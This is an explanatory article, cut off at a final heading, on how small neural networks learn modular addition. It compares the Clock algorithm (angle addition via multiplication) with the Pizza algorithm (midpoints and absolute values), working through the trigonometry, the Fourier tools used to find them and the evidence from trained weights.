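# Clock, Pizza and other algorithms that neural networks learn for modular addition

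## The task and the circular picture of numbers

Modular addition is addition on numbers arranged in a ring. The result is the remainder when the ordinary sum of two numbers is divided by a fixed number p, called the modulus. With p = 12, 8 + 6 = 2 mod 12, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. A clock face works the same way, so a six-hour shift that starts at 8 ends at 2.

Small neural networks learn this task to perfect accuracy, and researchers have examined their internals to find out how. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out one method from the weights of a trained network. This method, later named the Clock, adds two angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described a second method, the Pizza, in networks of nearly the same design. It uses the midpoint between two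 points on a circle. Since 2025, other researchers have argued that the two methods are really one. The disagreement matters outside arithmetic because many attempts to explain how networks work internally rely on universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar data form similar internal mechanisms.

### Why researchers use this task

The task is small enough to check completely. For p = 59, a common choice in this work, there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, and the right answer to each is known in advance. If someone proposes a formula for what a network computes, anyone can compare the two on every possible input, which can't be done with photographs or English sentences. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still treats the task as a canonical problem for studying how networks generalise.

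Checking a network's answer to every input doesn't explain how it gets those answers, though. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses this exhaustive check as its baseline, treating the network as a black box and recording its output for every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, are harsher and count such a listing as zero understanding of how the network functions. They have a point, since every network that solves the task produces the same table of 3,481 correct answers, and the table can't distinguish one network from another.

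### From two numbers to an answer

The networks in the original dispute are single-layer transformers, small versions of the type of network behind current language models. They process a pair such as (8, 6) in four stages.

The network first looks up a vector for each number, called its embedding. In the models of Zhong and colleagues, each embedding is a list of 128 values, all adjustable in training. Nothing in the starting values indicates that 8 follows 7, so before training the 59 numbers are arbitrary labels.

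Attention then moves information between the two positions. At each position, an attention head computes weights from the vectors, applies a linear transformation to both vectors, and mixes the results in proportion to the weights. The weights might be 0.7 and 0.3 for (8, 6), and 0.4 and 0.6 for (9, 6). The network adds the mixture to the vector already in that position, which a skip connection carries forward unchanged.

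The 128 values then go to 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values, adds a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. This cut-off is called the ReLU (rectified linear unit). For example, it leaves 1.3 unchanged and turns −0.4 into 0.

Finally, the network combines the neurons' outputs into p scores called logits, one for each candidate answer c. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest logit.

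Everything in this chain is a weighted sum except the attention weights and the ReLU, so attention is the obvious place for one input to multiply another. A head scales the vector for 6 by a number that depends on the 8 next to it.

Zhong and colleagues took that possibility away from one of their two reference networks by fixing every attention weight at 1. Write x_a and x_b for the two embeddings, and M for the combined linear map of the attention heads. The vector that reaches the neurons at the second position is then

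x_b + M(x_a + x_b).

The separate x_b term is the copy carried by the skip connection. Without it, the transformer becomes an ordinary feed-forward network whose input is the sum x_a + x_b, which is the same for (8, 6) and (6, 8).

Yip and colleagues study a version with an equals sign in the last position. The resemblance is closer in this version, because the skip connection carries the same vector whatever the two numbers are. They also fix the weights at 1/2, which gives an average, whereas Zhong and colleagues use a sum. This doesn't change what the network can compute, since later weights can absorb the factor of two.

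### Model A and Model B

Model A has constant attention, and Model B has ordinary learned attention. Their designs are otherwise the same, with one layer, width 128, four attention heads of 32 dimensions each, and p = 59.

Zhong and colleagues trained on a random 80% of the 3,481 pairs, about 2,785, and held back the other 696 or so. They used the AdamW training procedure with a learning rate of 0.001 for 20,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. Each pass used all the training pairs in a single batch, so they adjusted the weights 20,000 times. They set weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, to 2. Most runs reached 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs, and the researchers discarded the rest.

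A network that gets every held-out pair right must have learned some general rule, because a stored table of the training pairs has no entries for the others. Perfect accuracy doesn't show which rule it learned. Networks on this task often begin by memorizing the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on only 30% of the pairs for p = 113. The networks fitted the training pairs early but got the others right only after roughly 10,000 epochs, a delayed jump called grokking.

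Zhong and colleagues read Model A as a Pizza and Model B as a Clock. (Anyone who consults the paper should know that the opening of its fourth section swaps the labels by mistake.)

### Numbers on a circle

Nothing in the set-up imposes a circle. Yet in both models the trained embeddings of 0 to 58 lie, to a good approximation, on circles. In a circular embedding each number a sits at the point

(cos w_k a, sin w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/p.

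Here w_k = 360k/p degrees is the angle between one number and the next. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers 0 to p−1 wind around the circle.

With p = 12 and k = 1, consecutive numbers are 30° apart, as on a clock face, but the angles are measured anticlockwise from the right. So 8 is at 240°, the point (−0.50, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, the point (−1, 0). Their sum modulo 12 is 2, which is at 60°, the point (0.50, 0.87).

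With k = 5 the angle becomes 150°. The number 8 now lands at 8 × 150° = 1,200°, which is three full turns plus 120°. The twelve points on the circle are the same as before, but the numbers occupy them in a different order.

| k | Angle from one number to the next | Order around the circle, anticlockwise from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| 5 | 150° | 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7 |
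| 7 | 210° | 0, 7, 2, 9, 4, 11, 6, 1, 8, 3, 10, 5 |
| 2 | 60° | 0 and 6, 1 and 7, 2 and 8, 3 and 9, 4 and 10, 5 and 11 |

Adding angles still works after the numbers are rearranged. For example, at k = 5 the angles of 8 and 6 are 120° and 180°, which add up to 300°, the angle of 2. The row for k = 7 is the row for k = 5 read backwards, because k and p − k always give mirror images.

In the last row, 2 divides 12, so the numbers share points in pairs, and a network with only this circle could not distinguish the answer 2 from the answer 8. A prime modulus such as 59 avoids this problem, because every k from 1 to 58 gives 59 separate points. If mirror images count as the same circle, there are 29 different circles.

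*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule behind the reordering. When k and p have no common factor, neighbours on the circle differ by d, the number for which k × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. In the table, k is 5 and p is 12. Since 5 × 5 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12, d is 5 and neighbours differ by 5.

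The same arithmetic applies to the three main circles that Zhong and colleagues found in Model A, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For k = 17 the step is 7, since 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1, and the circle starts 0, 7, 14, 21. For k = 3 the step is 20, so the circle starts 0, 20, 40, 1, 21. For k = 44 the step is 4, but the numbers run clockwise.

McCracken and colleagues use the step size to relabel the numbers so that any such circle looks like the one for k = 1, which makes neurons of different frequencies directly comparable. Two networks with different frequencies may therefore be using the same method on reshuffled labels, so a difference in frequencies alone is not evidence that their methods differ.

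### How to find a circle in 128 dimensions

A circle inside a list of 128 values per number isn't visible to the eye. Researchers rely on two standard tools to find it, and a toy case shows both. Suppose p = 4 and a network gives each number three values:

| Number | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −0.1 |

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they spread out most, and so on. These directions are called the principal components. Here the variances along x, y and z are 2, 2 and 0.01, so the first two components account for 99.75% of the total. Dropping z leaves four points a quarter-turn apart on a circle of radius 2. In a real network the principal components don't line up with the coordinate axes, but the analysis still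 finds them.

A circle spreads its points equally along two directions, so it takes up two components. Zhong and colleagues therefore examine the first and second components together, then the third and fourth, then the fifth and sixth. In Model A, each pair corresponds to one of the three circles above.

The discrete Fourier transform supplies the frequency. It measures how well a list of p values matches waves of each frequency, by multiplying the list term by term with the wave and adding up. The x column is (2, 0, −2, 0). Against the cosine wave for k = 1, which is (1, 0, −1, 0), it gives 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 4. Against the wave for k = 2, which is (1, −1, 1, −1), it gives 2 + 0 − 2 + 0 = 0. So x is a pure wave of frequency 1. The z column gives 0 at k = 1 and 0.4 at k = 2, and is thus a faint wave of frequency 2. (A full transform uses sine waves as well, which pick up the y column.)

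In a network trained with p = 113, Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding had appreciable strength at only six of the 56 distinguishable frequencies. The later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Zhong and colleagues used the same transform to define a score that reaches 100% when the first four principal components are pure waves. Models A and B both score about 99.8%.

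Circles are not inevitable. Waves can represent modular addition, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) cautions that training need not discover them. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks whose embeddings form no circle.

### Same answers, different computation?

Model A and Model B both answer all 3,481 pairs correctly, and both start by placing the numbers on circles. What would show that they compute the answers differently?

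The answers alone can't distinguish the methods, but the scores behind them can. For each input, a network gives each of the 59 possible answers a score, called a logit, and picks the highest. Across all inputs, that makes 59 × 59 × 59 = 205,379 logits per network. Two methods that always pick the same answer can still differ in how far its logit exceeds the others, or in which sums they answer more confidently. Researchers can also change an embedding slightly and measure the effect on a logit, remove all circles but one and check which sums go wrong, or examine the inputs to the neurons.

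Two systems can compute the same sum differently by following different steps or by carrying out the same steps on different equipment. One person finds 8 + 6 mod 12 by adding to get 14 and subtracting 12, while another counts six hours on from 8. Their steps differ, so they use different algorithms. Someone who does the first person's sum on an abacus uses the same algorithm with different equipment. In a neural network, the equipment is the circuit, the particular weights and neurons that carry out the steps.

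The distinction is old in neuroscience. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) borrows it from David Marr, who distinguished between what a system computes, the steps it takes, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Models A and B compute the same thing with different weights. The dispute is about the steps they take, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the distinction between steps and parts is less clear in neural networks.

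Papers on modular addition differ in what they call an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues identify a Pizza by the pattern of its logits, even if the circuits that produce the pattern differ. McCracken and colleagues note that earlier authors used "algorithm" for what a circuit does at a single frequency, whereas they reserve the word for the strategy of the whole network. On their account, Clock and Pizza resemble two programs that implement the same search procedure, one with a linked list and the other with a queue.

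*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that neurons represent the inputs in the same way in networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention. Measurements on trained networks can confirm or refute this claim, but they can't settle whether the linked list and the queue are one algorithm or two, because that depends on how coarse a description one accepts.

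## The Clock algorithm adds angles by multiplication

On the 12-point circle, 8 + 6 becomes 240° + 180°. A network can't add these angles directly, because an embedding holds a point's coordinates, which are the cosine and sine of its angle, and adding coordinates doesn't add angles. The Clock multiplies the coordinates instead. Nanda and colleagues called this method Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues named it the Clock.

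### The three steps

The first step, the circular embedding, puts a at angle θ = w_k a and b at angle φ = w_k b.

The second step finds the point whose angle is the sum of the two angles. It uses the angle-sum identities from school trigonometry:

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

sin(θ + φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ

The third step compares this point with the position of each candidate answer c, at the angle ψ = w_k c:

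cos(θ + φ − ψ) = cos(θ + φ) cos ψ + sin(θ + φ) sin ψ

This value, which is cos(w_k(a+b−c)), is the logit for c. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because θ + φ − ψ is then a whole number of turns. Putting the second step into the third gives the full formula for one circle:

logit = (cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ) cos ψ + (sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ) sin ψ

For 8 + 6 mod 12 with k = 1, the two points are (−0.50, −0.87) and (−1, 0). The second step gives

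cosine: (−0.50)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.50

sine: (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.50)(0) = 0.87

The point (0.50, 0.87) is at 60°, the position of 2. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, so the algorithm needs no separate step to wrap around. The logit is 1 for the answer 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, on the opposite side.

With a larger modulus, neighbouring points are closer together. For p = 113, they are 3.2° apart, and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks add up cosines from several circles, which separates the right answer from the rest. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn of 113. On the circle with k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990. Its two scores add up to 0.008, compared with 2 for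 the right answer.

### Why multiplication is the hard part

The first step is a lookup. The third is a weighted sum, because cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed numbers for each c that the network can store as weights. Only the second step multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b.

A weighted sum of the two embeddings can't compute the cosine of the summed angle, because it always has the form f(a) + g(b). Suppose each input is either 0 or 6 on the 12-point circle. For any f and g, the values for (0, 0) and (6, 6) have the same total as the values for (0, 6) and (6, 0), because both totals equal f(0) + f(6) + g(0) + g(6). But the cosine of the summed angle is 1 for the first two pairs and −1 for the other two, so the totals would have to be 2 and −2.

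Attention can do the multiplication that the Clock algorithm needs. *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them* classifies attention as a layer that multiplies one signal by another, and shows that such layers strictly enlarge the set of functions a network can represent.

The networks of Nanda and colleagues produce their answer at an equals sign that follows the two numbers. An attention head at that position divides its attention between a and b, with at most 0.4% on average going to the equals sign itself. If A is the weight on a, and v(a) and v(b) are the vectors that the head carries over from the two numbers, its output is

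A v(a) + (1 − A) v(b).

In the trained network, A turned out to be a simple wave:

A ≈ 0.5 + α(cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)),

plus a smaller sine term of the same form. This explains 98% to 99% of the variation in each of the four heads, with α between 0.26 and 0.29 in size.

Suppose α = 0.25 on the 12-point circle, with the sine term ignored. For the pair (8, 6), the weight on 8 is 0.5 + 0.25 × (−0.5 + 1) = 0.625. For (8, 0), it is 0.5 + 0.25 × (−0.5 − 1) = 0.125. The vector for 8 therefore gets five times as much weight when paired with 6 as when paired with 0.

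Now suppose that v(a) contains sin θ and v(b) contains sin φ, where θ and φ are again the angles of a and b. Multiplying out the head's output gives

0.5(sin θ + sin φ) + α(cos θ sin θ + cos φ sin φ) − α(sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ).

The last bracket is sin(θ + φ), the sine of the summed angle. Every other term depends on one number only.

### The evidence from a trained network

Nanda and colleagues did most of their analysis on the p = 113 network with five main frequencies. They worked backwards from the output.

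Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the table of weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits with an error below 0.55% of the table's size. In the neurons' combined output along the cosine direction at frequency 14, the two largest terms were the product of the two cosines, with a coefficient of 44.6, and the product of the two sines, with a coefficient of −43.6. These are close to the equal and opposite coefficients that the identity for cos(w_14(a+b)) requires. For each of the ten directions, a single cosine or sine of the summed angle explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation in this output.

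The logits also fit the Clock algorithm. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w_k(a+b−c)) explains 95% of the variation in all 113 × 113 × 113 = 1,442,897 logits. The sum has only five adjustable numbers, one per frequency, so it is unlikely to fit this well by chance.

For 433 of the network's 512 neurons, a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. Such a polynomial can include products like cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b).

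A good fit could still miss what the network depends on, so the researchers also replaced or deleted parts of the computation. They measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer less probability. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' outputs with their polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
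| Keep only the neuron terms in cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Delete all other frequencies from the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' outputs | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete those ten directions | 5.27 |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because without those directions the network does worse than uniform guessing. The improvements in the other rows are differences between tiny losses, but they show that removing everything outside the proposed algorithm doesn't hurt the network's performance.

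Four more networks with different random starting weights gave similar results, with three or four key frequencies each. Removing these frequencies from the logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the depth and the amount of training data, and concluded that every network that generalised under weight decay used some version of the algorithm. But the cosine formula fit some networks much better than others. It explained 99.0% of the variation in logits in a network trained on 70% of the pairs, but only 63.9% in one trained on 80%.

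### Where the products arise

Most of these tests examine the end of the network's computation. The fits to the logits and to the ten directions, and the deletions from them, establish that the network's scores depend on a+b through a few frequencies. These results would be the same however the network computed cos(w_k(a+b)). The polynomial fits to the neurons, one stage earlier, show that products exist after the ReLU, but not whether attention or the ReLU created them.

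*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) makes a similar distinction for networks that generate an image of the answer. It argues that one has to find the terms that combine a factor from a with a factor from b, not just periodic patterns somewhere in the network. In its model, the separate factors appear in the attention layer and their products in the feed-forward layer.

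For the 2023 network, the relevant evidence is the analysis of the attention heads, and it's mixed. One head has a weight that varies at frequency 35 and carries vectors of the same frequency, so it forms products as in the calculation above. A second head does this at frequency 52. The other two heads both have weights that vary at frequency 42, but in opposite directions, so that their weights on a add up to almost exactly 1. They also carry nearly identical vectors, with all five frequencies in them. Their combined output is

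A v(a) + (1 − A) v(b) + (1 − A) v(a) + A v(b) = v(a) + v(b),

and the products cancel. Nanda and colleagues concluded that these two heads merely amplify the embeddings.

This has a consequence for the other three frequencies. At 14, 41 and 42 the neurons receive little more than a plain sum of the two embeddings, much as they would with constant attention. The sums of angles nevertheless come out about as cleanly at 41 and 42 as at 35:

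| Frequency | Does a head form the products? | Fit to cos(w_k(a+b)) | Fit to sin(w_k(a+b)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | No | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 35 | Yes | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| 41 | No | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 42 | No | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 52 | Yes | 97.4% | 98.2% |

So in the network that gave rise to the Clock, attention accounts for the products at two of the five frequencies, and the neurons have to produce the rest. This agrees with McCracken and colleagues' later finding that first-layer neurons mostly receive the sum of a sinusoid in *a* and a sinusoid in *b*.

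Descriptions of the Clock differ on which layers carry out the second step, the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues assign it to the attention and neuron layers together. Zhong and colleagues call attention's ability to multiply crucial to the algorithm, while Yip and colleagues describe the Clock as a method in which the neuron layer multiplies its inputs. Deleting the attention heads raises the loss to 24.3, but this doesn't show where the multiplication happens, because without the heads no information about a or b reaches the equals sign.

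### Several routes to the same logits

Even a 95% fit to the Clock's logits is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Pizza's logits are the same cosine multiplied by |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that either one explains 81% of the variation in the other's. This figure follows from the extra factor alone. Over a full circle, |cos| averages 2/π, or about 0.637, and its square averages 0.5, so the share explained is 0.637² / 0.5 = 0.81. A fit of 95% is therefore better than a pure Pizza could give, but the 63.9% network offers no such support for the Clock. Zhong and colleagues also tested how a logit responds to small changes in each embedding.

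Logits of exactly the Clock's form can also come from a network without attention. One way is to use neurons that square their input, since (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy contains a product. Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) trained two-layer networks of this kind. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates the weights that solve the task. A neuron receives cos(w_k a + φ₁) + cos(w_k b + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed shifts, squares the total, and passes it to candidate c with weight cos(w_k c + φ₁ + φ₂). Twice the product of the two cosines is

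cos(w_k(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w_k(a−b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

If many neurons have different shifts, the unwanted terms average out and leave a multiple of cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

The ordinary ReLU also works. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that with the same pattern of weights and random, independent shifts, the chance of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Averaged over the shifts, each neuron contributes 4/(3π²), or about 0.135, times cos(w_k(a+b−c)) to the logit for c. This is the Clock's formula, even though no component of the network multiplies one signal by another.

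The proof uses weights chosen by hand, but training can produce similar ones. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* found that in ReLU networks without attention, trained with p = 23, each neuron settles on a single frequency and its incoming and outgoing weights become coupled.

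## The Pizza algorithm locates the midpoint of two inputs

Model A's attention is constant, so its attention heads can't do the Clock's multiplication. Zhong and colleagues proposed that it uses the Pizza algorithm instead. The Pizza starts from the same circular embedding as the Clock, takes the midpoint of the two embedded inputs, and gets the answer from the direction of that point.

### One line for each sum

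The first coordinate of the midpoint is the average of the two inputs' cosines, and the second is the average of their sines. Two school identities turn a sum of cosines, or a sum of sines, into a product. They give

midpoint = cos(w_k(a−b)/2) × (cos(w_k(a+b)/2), sin(w_k(a+b)/2)).

The bracketed term is a point on the circle at half the angle of the sum, so it depends only on a+b. The factor in front is a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on a−b. It moves the midpoint along the line through the centre and that point, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line.

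On the 12-point circle with k = 1, these are the pairs that add up to 2:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 30° | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 30° | 0.866 |
| (11, 3) | 30° | 0.5 |
| (10, 4) | none | 0 |
| (9, 5) | 210° | 0.5 |
| (8, 6) | 210° | 0.866 |
| (7, 7) | 210° | 1 |

Each of the twelve sums has its own line, and neighbouring lines are 15° apart. The points closer to the line for 2 than to any other line form two opposite slices, each 15° wide, centred on 30° and 210°. In general there are 2p slices, two for each sum. For p = 59 that makes 118 slices, each about 3° wide.

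The slices give the algorithm its name. The Clock sends every pair with the sum 2 to the same point on the rim of the circle, at 60°, while the Pizza spreads those pairs over two slices inside the circle.

Averaging is a weighted sum, so a network can do it without attention or a ReLU. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe this step as vector addition that is entirely linear in the embeddings. The nonlinear part of the Pizza algorithm is finding which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

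### Doubling the angle with absolute values

When the answer is 2, the midpoint may lie at 30° or at 210°. Doubling either angle gives 60°, the position of 2, because 420° is the same direction as 60°.

The network therefore has to turn a point in direction t into the cosine and sine of 2t. Zhong and colleagues point out that absolute values nearly do this:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides are equal at every multiple of 45° and differ by at most 0.168 in between. The difference is largest near 20°, where the left side is 0.598 and the right side is 0.766. The same formula with both axes turned by 45° approximates the sine of 2t.

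A ReLU layer can produce absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Two neurons with opposite incoming weights are enough for each one.

If the midpoint has coordinates (x, y), the example circuit that Zhong and colleagues give is

α = |x| − |y|

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2.

Absolute values grow in proportion to the distance from the centre, which is |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|. So α is approximately this distance times cos(w_k(a+b)), and β is approximately this distance times sin(w_k(a+b)). The final step is the same as in the Clock. The network compares (α, β) with the position of each candidate c:

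logit = α cos(w_k c) + β sin(w_k c) ≈ |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The extra factor is the same for every candidate, so the right answer still has the highest logit. But its lead over the others shrinks as the midpoint approaches the centre.

A network could identify the line more directly by projecting the midpoint onto each candidate's line and taking the absolute value. Zhong and colleagues report that this method isn't common in trained networks and would give a different pattern of logits.

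### Working out 8 + 6

The numbers 8 and 6 are at (−0.50, −0.87) and (−1, 0). Their midpoint is (−0.750, −0.433), in the direction 210° and at a distance of 0.866 from the centre. The circuit gives

α = 0.750 − 0.433 = 0.317

β = (1.183 − 0.317) / √2 = 0.612.

The point (0.317, 0.612) is at about 62.6°, while the exact doubled angle is 60°. The nearest answer is 2, which has a logit of 0.69, compared with 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 1. Exact doubling would give logits of 0.87 for 2 and 0.75 for both 1 and 3.

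The direction of (α, β) is off by at most about 3.2°. With p = 12 this doesn't change the answer, because neighbouring answers are 30° apart. With p = 59 they are 6.1° apart, so an error above 3.05° puts the direction closer to a wrong answer. On a single circle, the two-term circuit would get 10 of the 59 sums wrong. A network with this modulus therefore needs a more accurate approximation, more circles, or both.

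### Opposite points share a midpoint

The Pizza algorithm also fails when its two inputs are opposite each other on the circle, and better doubling can't fix this. On the 12-point circle, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The correct answers are 8 and 10, but α and β are zero for both pairs, so all twelve logits are tied at zero.

No later layer can determine the correct sum for both pairs, because averaging makes the two pairs identical. The six pairs of opposite points on the circle all have different sums. The Clock doesn't have this problem, and gives the correct answer for (1, 7) a logit of 1.

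When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, but some pairs come close. For p = 59, the midpoint of the most nearly opposite numbers is 0.027 from the centre. The right answer's score is then only 0.00015 higher than the best wrong answer's, compared with 0.0057 when the two inputs are equal. On each circle, 118 of the 3,481 possible input pairs are this close to opposite. Zhong and colleagues found that networks misclassify nearly opposite pairs more often than others, and that other circles, on which the same numbers aren't opposite, compensate.

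### Why the extra factor is hard to avoid

The factor cos(w_k(a−b)/2) doesn't depend on the particular choice of α and β. Zhong and colleagues prove this with a short lemma. Suppose a function of two angles x and y is a weighted sum of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y, and swapping x and y leaves it unchanged. Then it always has the form

cos((x−y)/2) g(x+y)

for some function g. The proof takes two lines. Because of the symmetry, both cosines must have the same weight A, and both sines must have the same weight B. The two identities from the start of this section then give

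A(cos x + cos y) + B(sin x + sin y) = cos((x−y)/2) × [2A cos((x+y)/2) + 2B sin((x+y)/2)].

In a network that adds the two embeddings together, every neuron that responds to only one circle and has no constant term receives an input of this form. The ReLU doesn't remove the factor, since halving a neuron's input also halves its output. The outputs of all the neurons for one circle therefore shrink together when a and b are nearly opposite, and so do the logits.

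Adding more neurons doesn't remove the factor either. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows this for neurons that square their input. The factor is then cos²(w_k(a−b)/2), which is the same for every neuron on the circle, so it can't average out.

The lemma also explains why some networks without attention avoid the problem. In the hand-built network of *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, each neuron's shifts for a and b, φ₁ and φ₂, are independent, so swapping a and b changes the neuron's input. The factor becomes |cos((w_k(a−b) + φ₁ − φ₂)/2)|, which differs from neuron to neuron. Its average over many neurons is about 0.64 for any a−b, so the logits take the Clock's form.

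Trained networks meet the conditions of the lemma only approximately, because their neurons have constant terms and weak traces of other frequencies. Zhong and colleagues also warn that a symmetric function can be locally asymmetric. For example, |x| + |y| equals x − y wherever x is positive and y is negative. They rely on measurements to show that the pattern appears in practice.

### The weights of one trained network

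To see whether training produces such a circuit, Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of one small network in detail. The network has no attention, adds the two embeddings, and passes the sum through two ReLU layers.

The weights that produce the 59 logits also contain circles, which match those in the embedding. Numbers that are neighbours on an input circle are also neighbours on the corresponding output circle. Each matched pair of circles carries out one instance of the Pizza algorithm. Most neurons between the embedding and the output have substantial connections to only one pair, so the instances run in parallel with little interference.

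The second ReLU layer was unnecessary. When the researchers removed its cut-off, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell slightly, from 6.20 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 × 10⁻⁷. This left the first ReLU layer as the only nonlinear step.

For the largest circle, 44 neurons in that layer have incoming weights above 0.1 in size. One of them computes ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253), where (x, y) is the network's version of the midpoint, and passes the result to an output direction with weight 1.326. Zhong and colleagues added up all 44 contributions for points on the rim, x = cos t and y = sin t. The total is close to

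8 cos(2t + 2).

The 8 is a scale factor, and the added 2 is a fixed rotation in radians (about 115°) that depends on how the axes of the two circles happen to be oriented. Apart from this scaling and rotation, the 44 neurons compute the cosine of the doubled angle.

The published weights reveal a further regularity. Each neuron responds most strongly to points in one direction, here called δ. For the neuron above, δ is −65°. If the neuron favours answers at twice this angle, its outgoing weight should follow cos(2δ + 2). The signs agree for all 44 neurons, and the sizes follow the same pattern:

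| Input to the ReLU | δ | cos(2δ + 2) | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253 | −65° | 0.96 | 1.326 |
| 1.210x − 0.370y + 0.198 | −17° | 0.16 | 0.142 |
| 0.252x + 1.247y + 0.140 | 79° | 0.03 | 0.078 |
| 1.038x + 0.905y + 0.190 | 41° | −0.96 | −1.346 |

Zhong and colleagues established the match by evaluating the formula, but didn't explain why so many neurons should add up to such a clean wave. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024) offered an explanation. Yip and colleagues printed the 44-neuron formula on their poster as an example of a brute-force description.

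### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The explanation treats the layer as a way to estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. Yip and colleagues developed this account in full in December 2024.

Suppose a neuron faces direction δ. For a midpoint in direction t, its output is proportional to ReLU(cos(t − δ)). Its outgoing weight for a candidate at angle ψ = w_k c is proportional to cos(2δ − ψ), as in the table above but without the fixed rotation. The neuron's contribution to the logit is the product of these two. Now imagine infinitely many neurons, evenly spread over all directions. Their sum becomes an integral:

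∫ ReLU(cos(t − δ)) cos(2δ − ψ) dδ = ⅔ cos(2t − ψ),

where δ runs over a full circle. Since 2t is w_k(a+b), or differs from it by a full turn, the right side is ⅔ cos(w_k(a+b−c)). Multiplying by the midpoint's distance from the centre gives the Pizza's logit.

The identity follows from substituting u = δ − t, which measures each neuron's direction from t. The integrand becomes ReLU(cos u) cos(2u + 2t − ψ). Expanding the second cosine splits it into a cos 2u term and a sin 2u term. The sin 2u term integrates to zero because ReLU(cos u) is the same for u and −u, while sin 2u changes sign. The other term gives cos(2t − ψ) times the integral of cos u cos 2u from −90° to 90°. That integral equals ⅔.

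For a real network, one can sort the neurons by direction and draw a rectangle for each. The rectangle's height is the value of the curve at the neuron's direction, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's weights.

The two-term circuit approximates the same integral with eight neurons. Each of its four absolute values is a pair of ReLUs facing opposite ways. The eight neurons face 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, and their outgoing weights are cos 2δ and sin 2δ, so α and β estimate the integral with eight rectangles of equal width. Sixteen evenly spaced neurons would keep the error in direction below 3.05°, which is enough to get all 59 sums right on one circle if rounding errors are negligible.

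*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) extends the idea from adding two numbers to adding m numbers. It gives a two-layer ReLU construction and notes that the construction's embedding weights resemble those of the Pizza algorithm.

### How closely trained networks follow the integral

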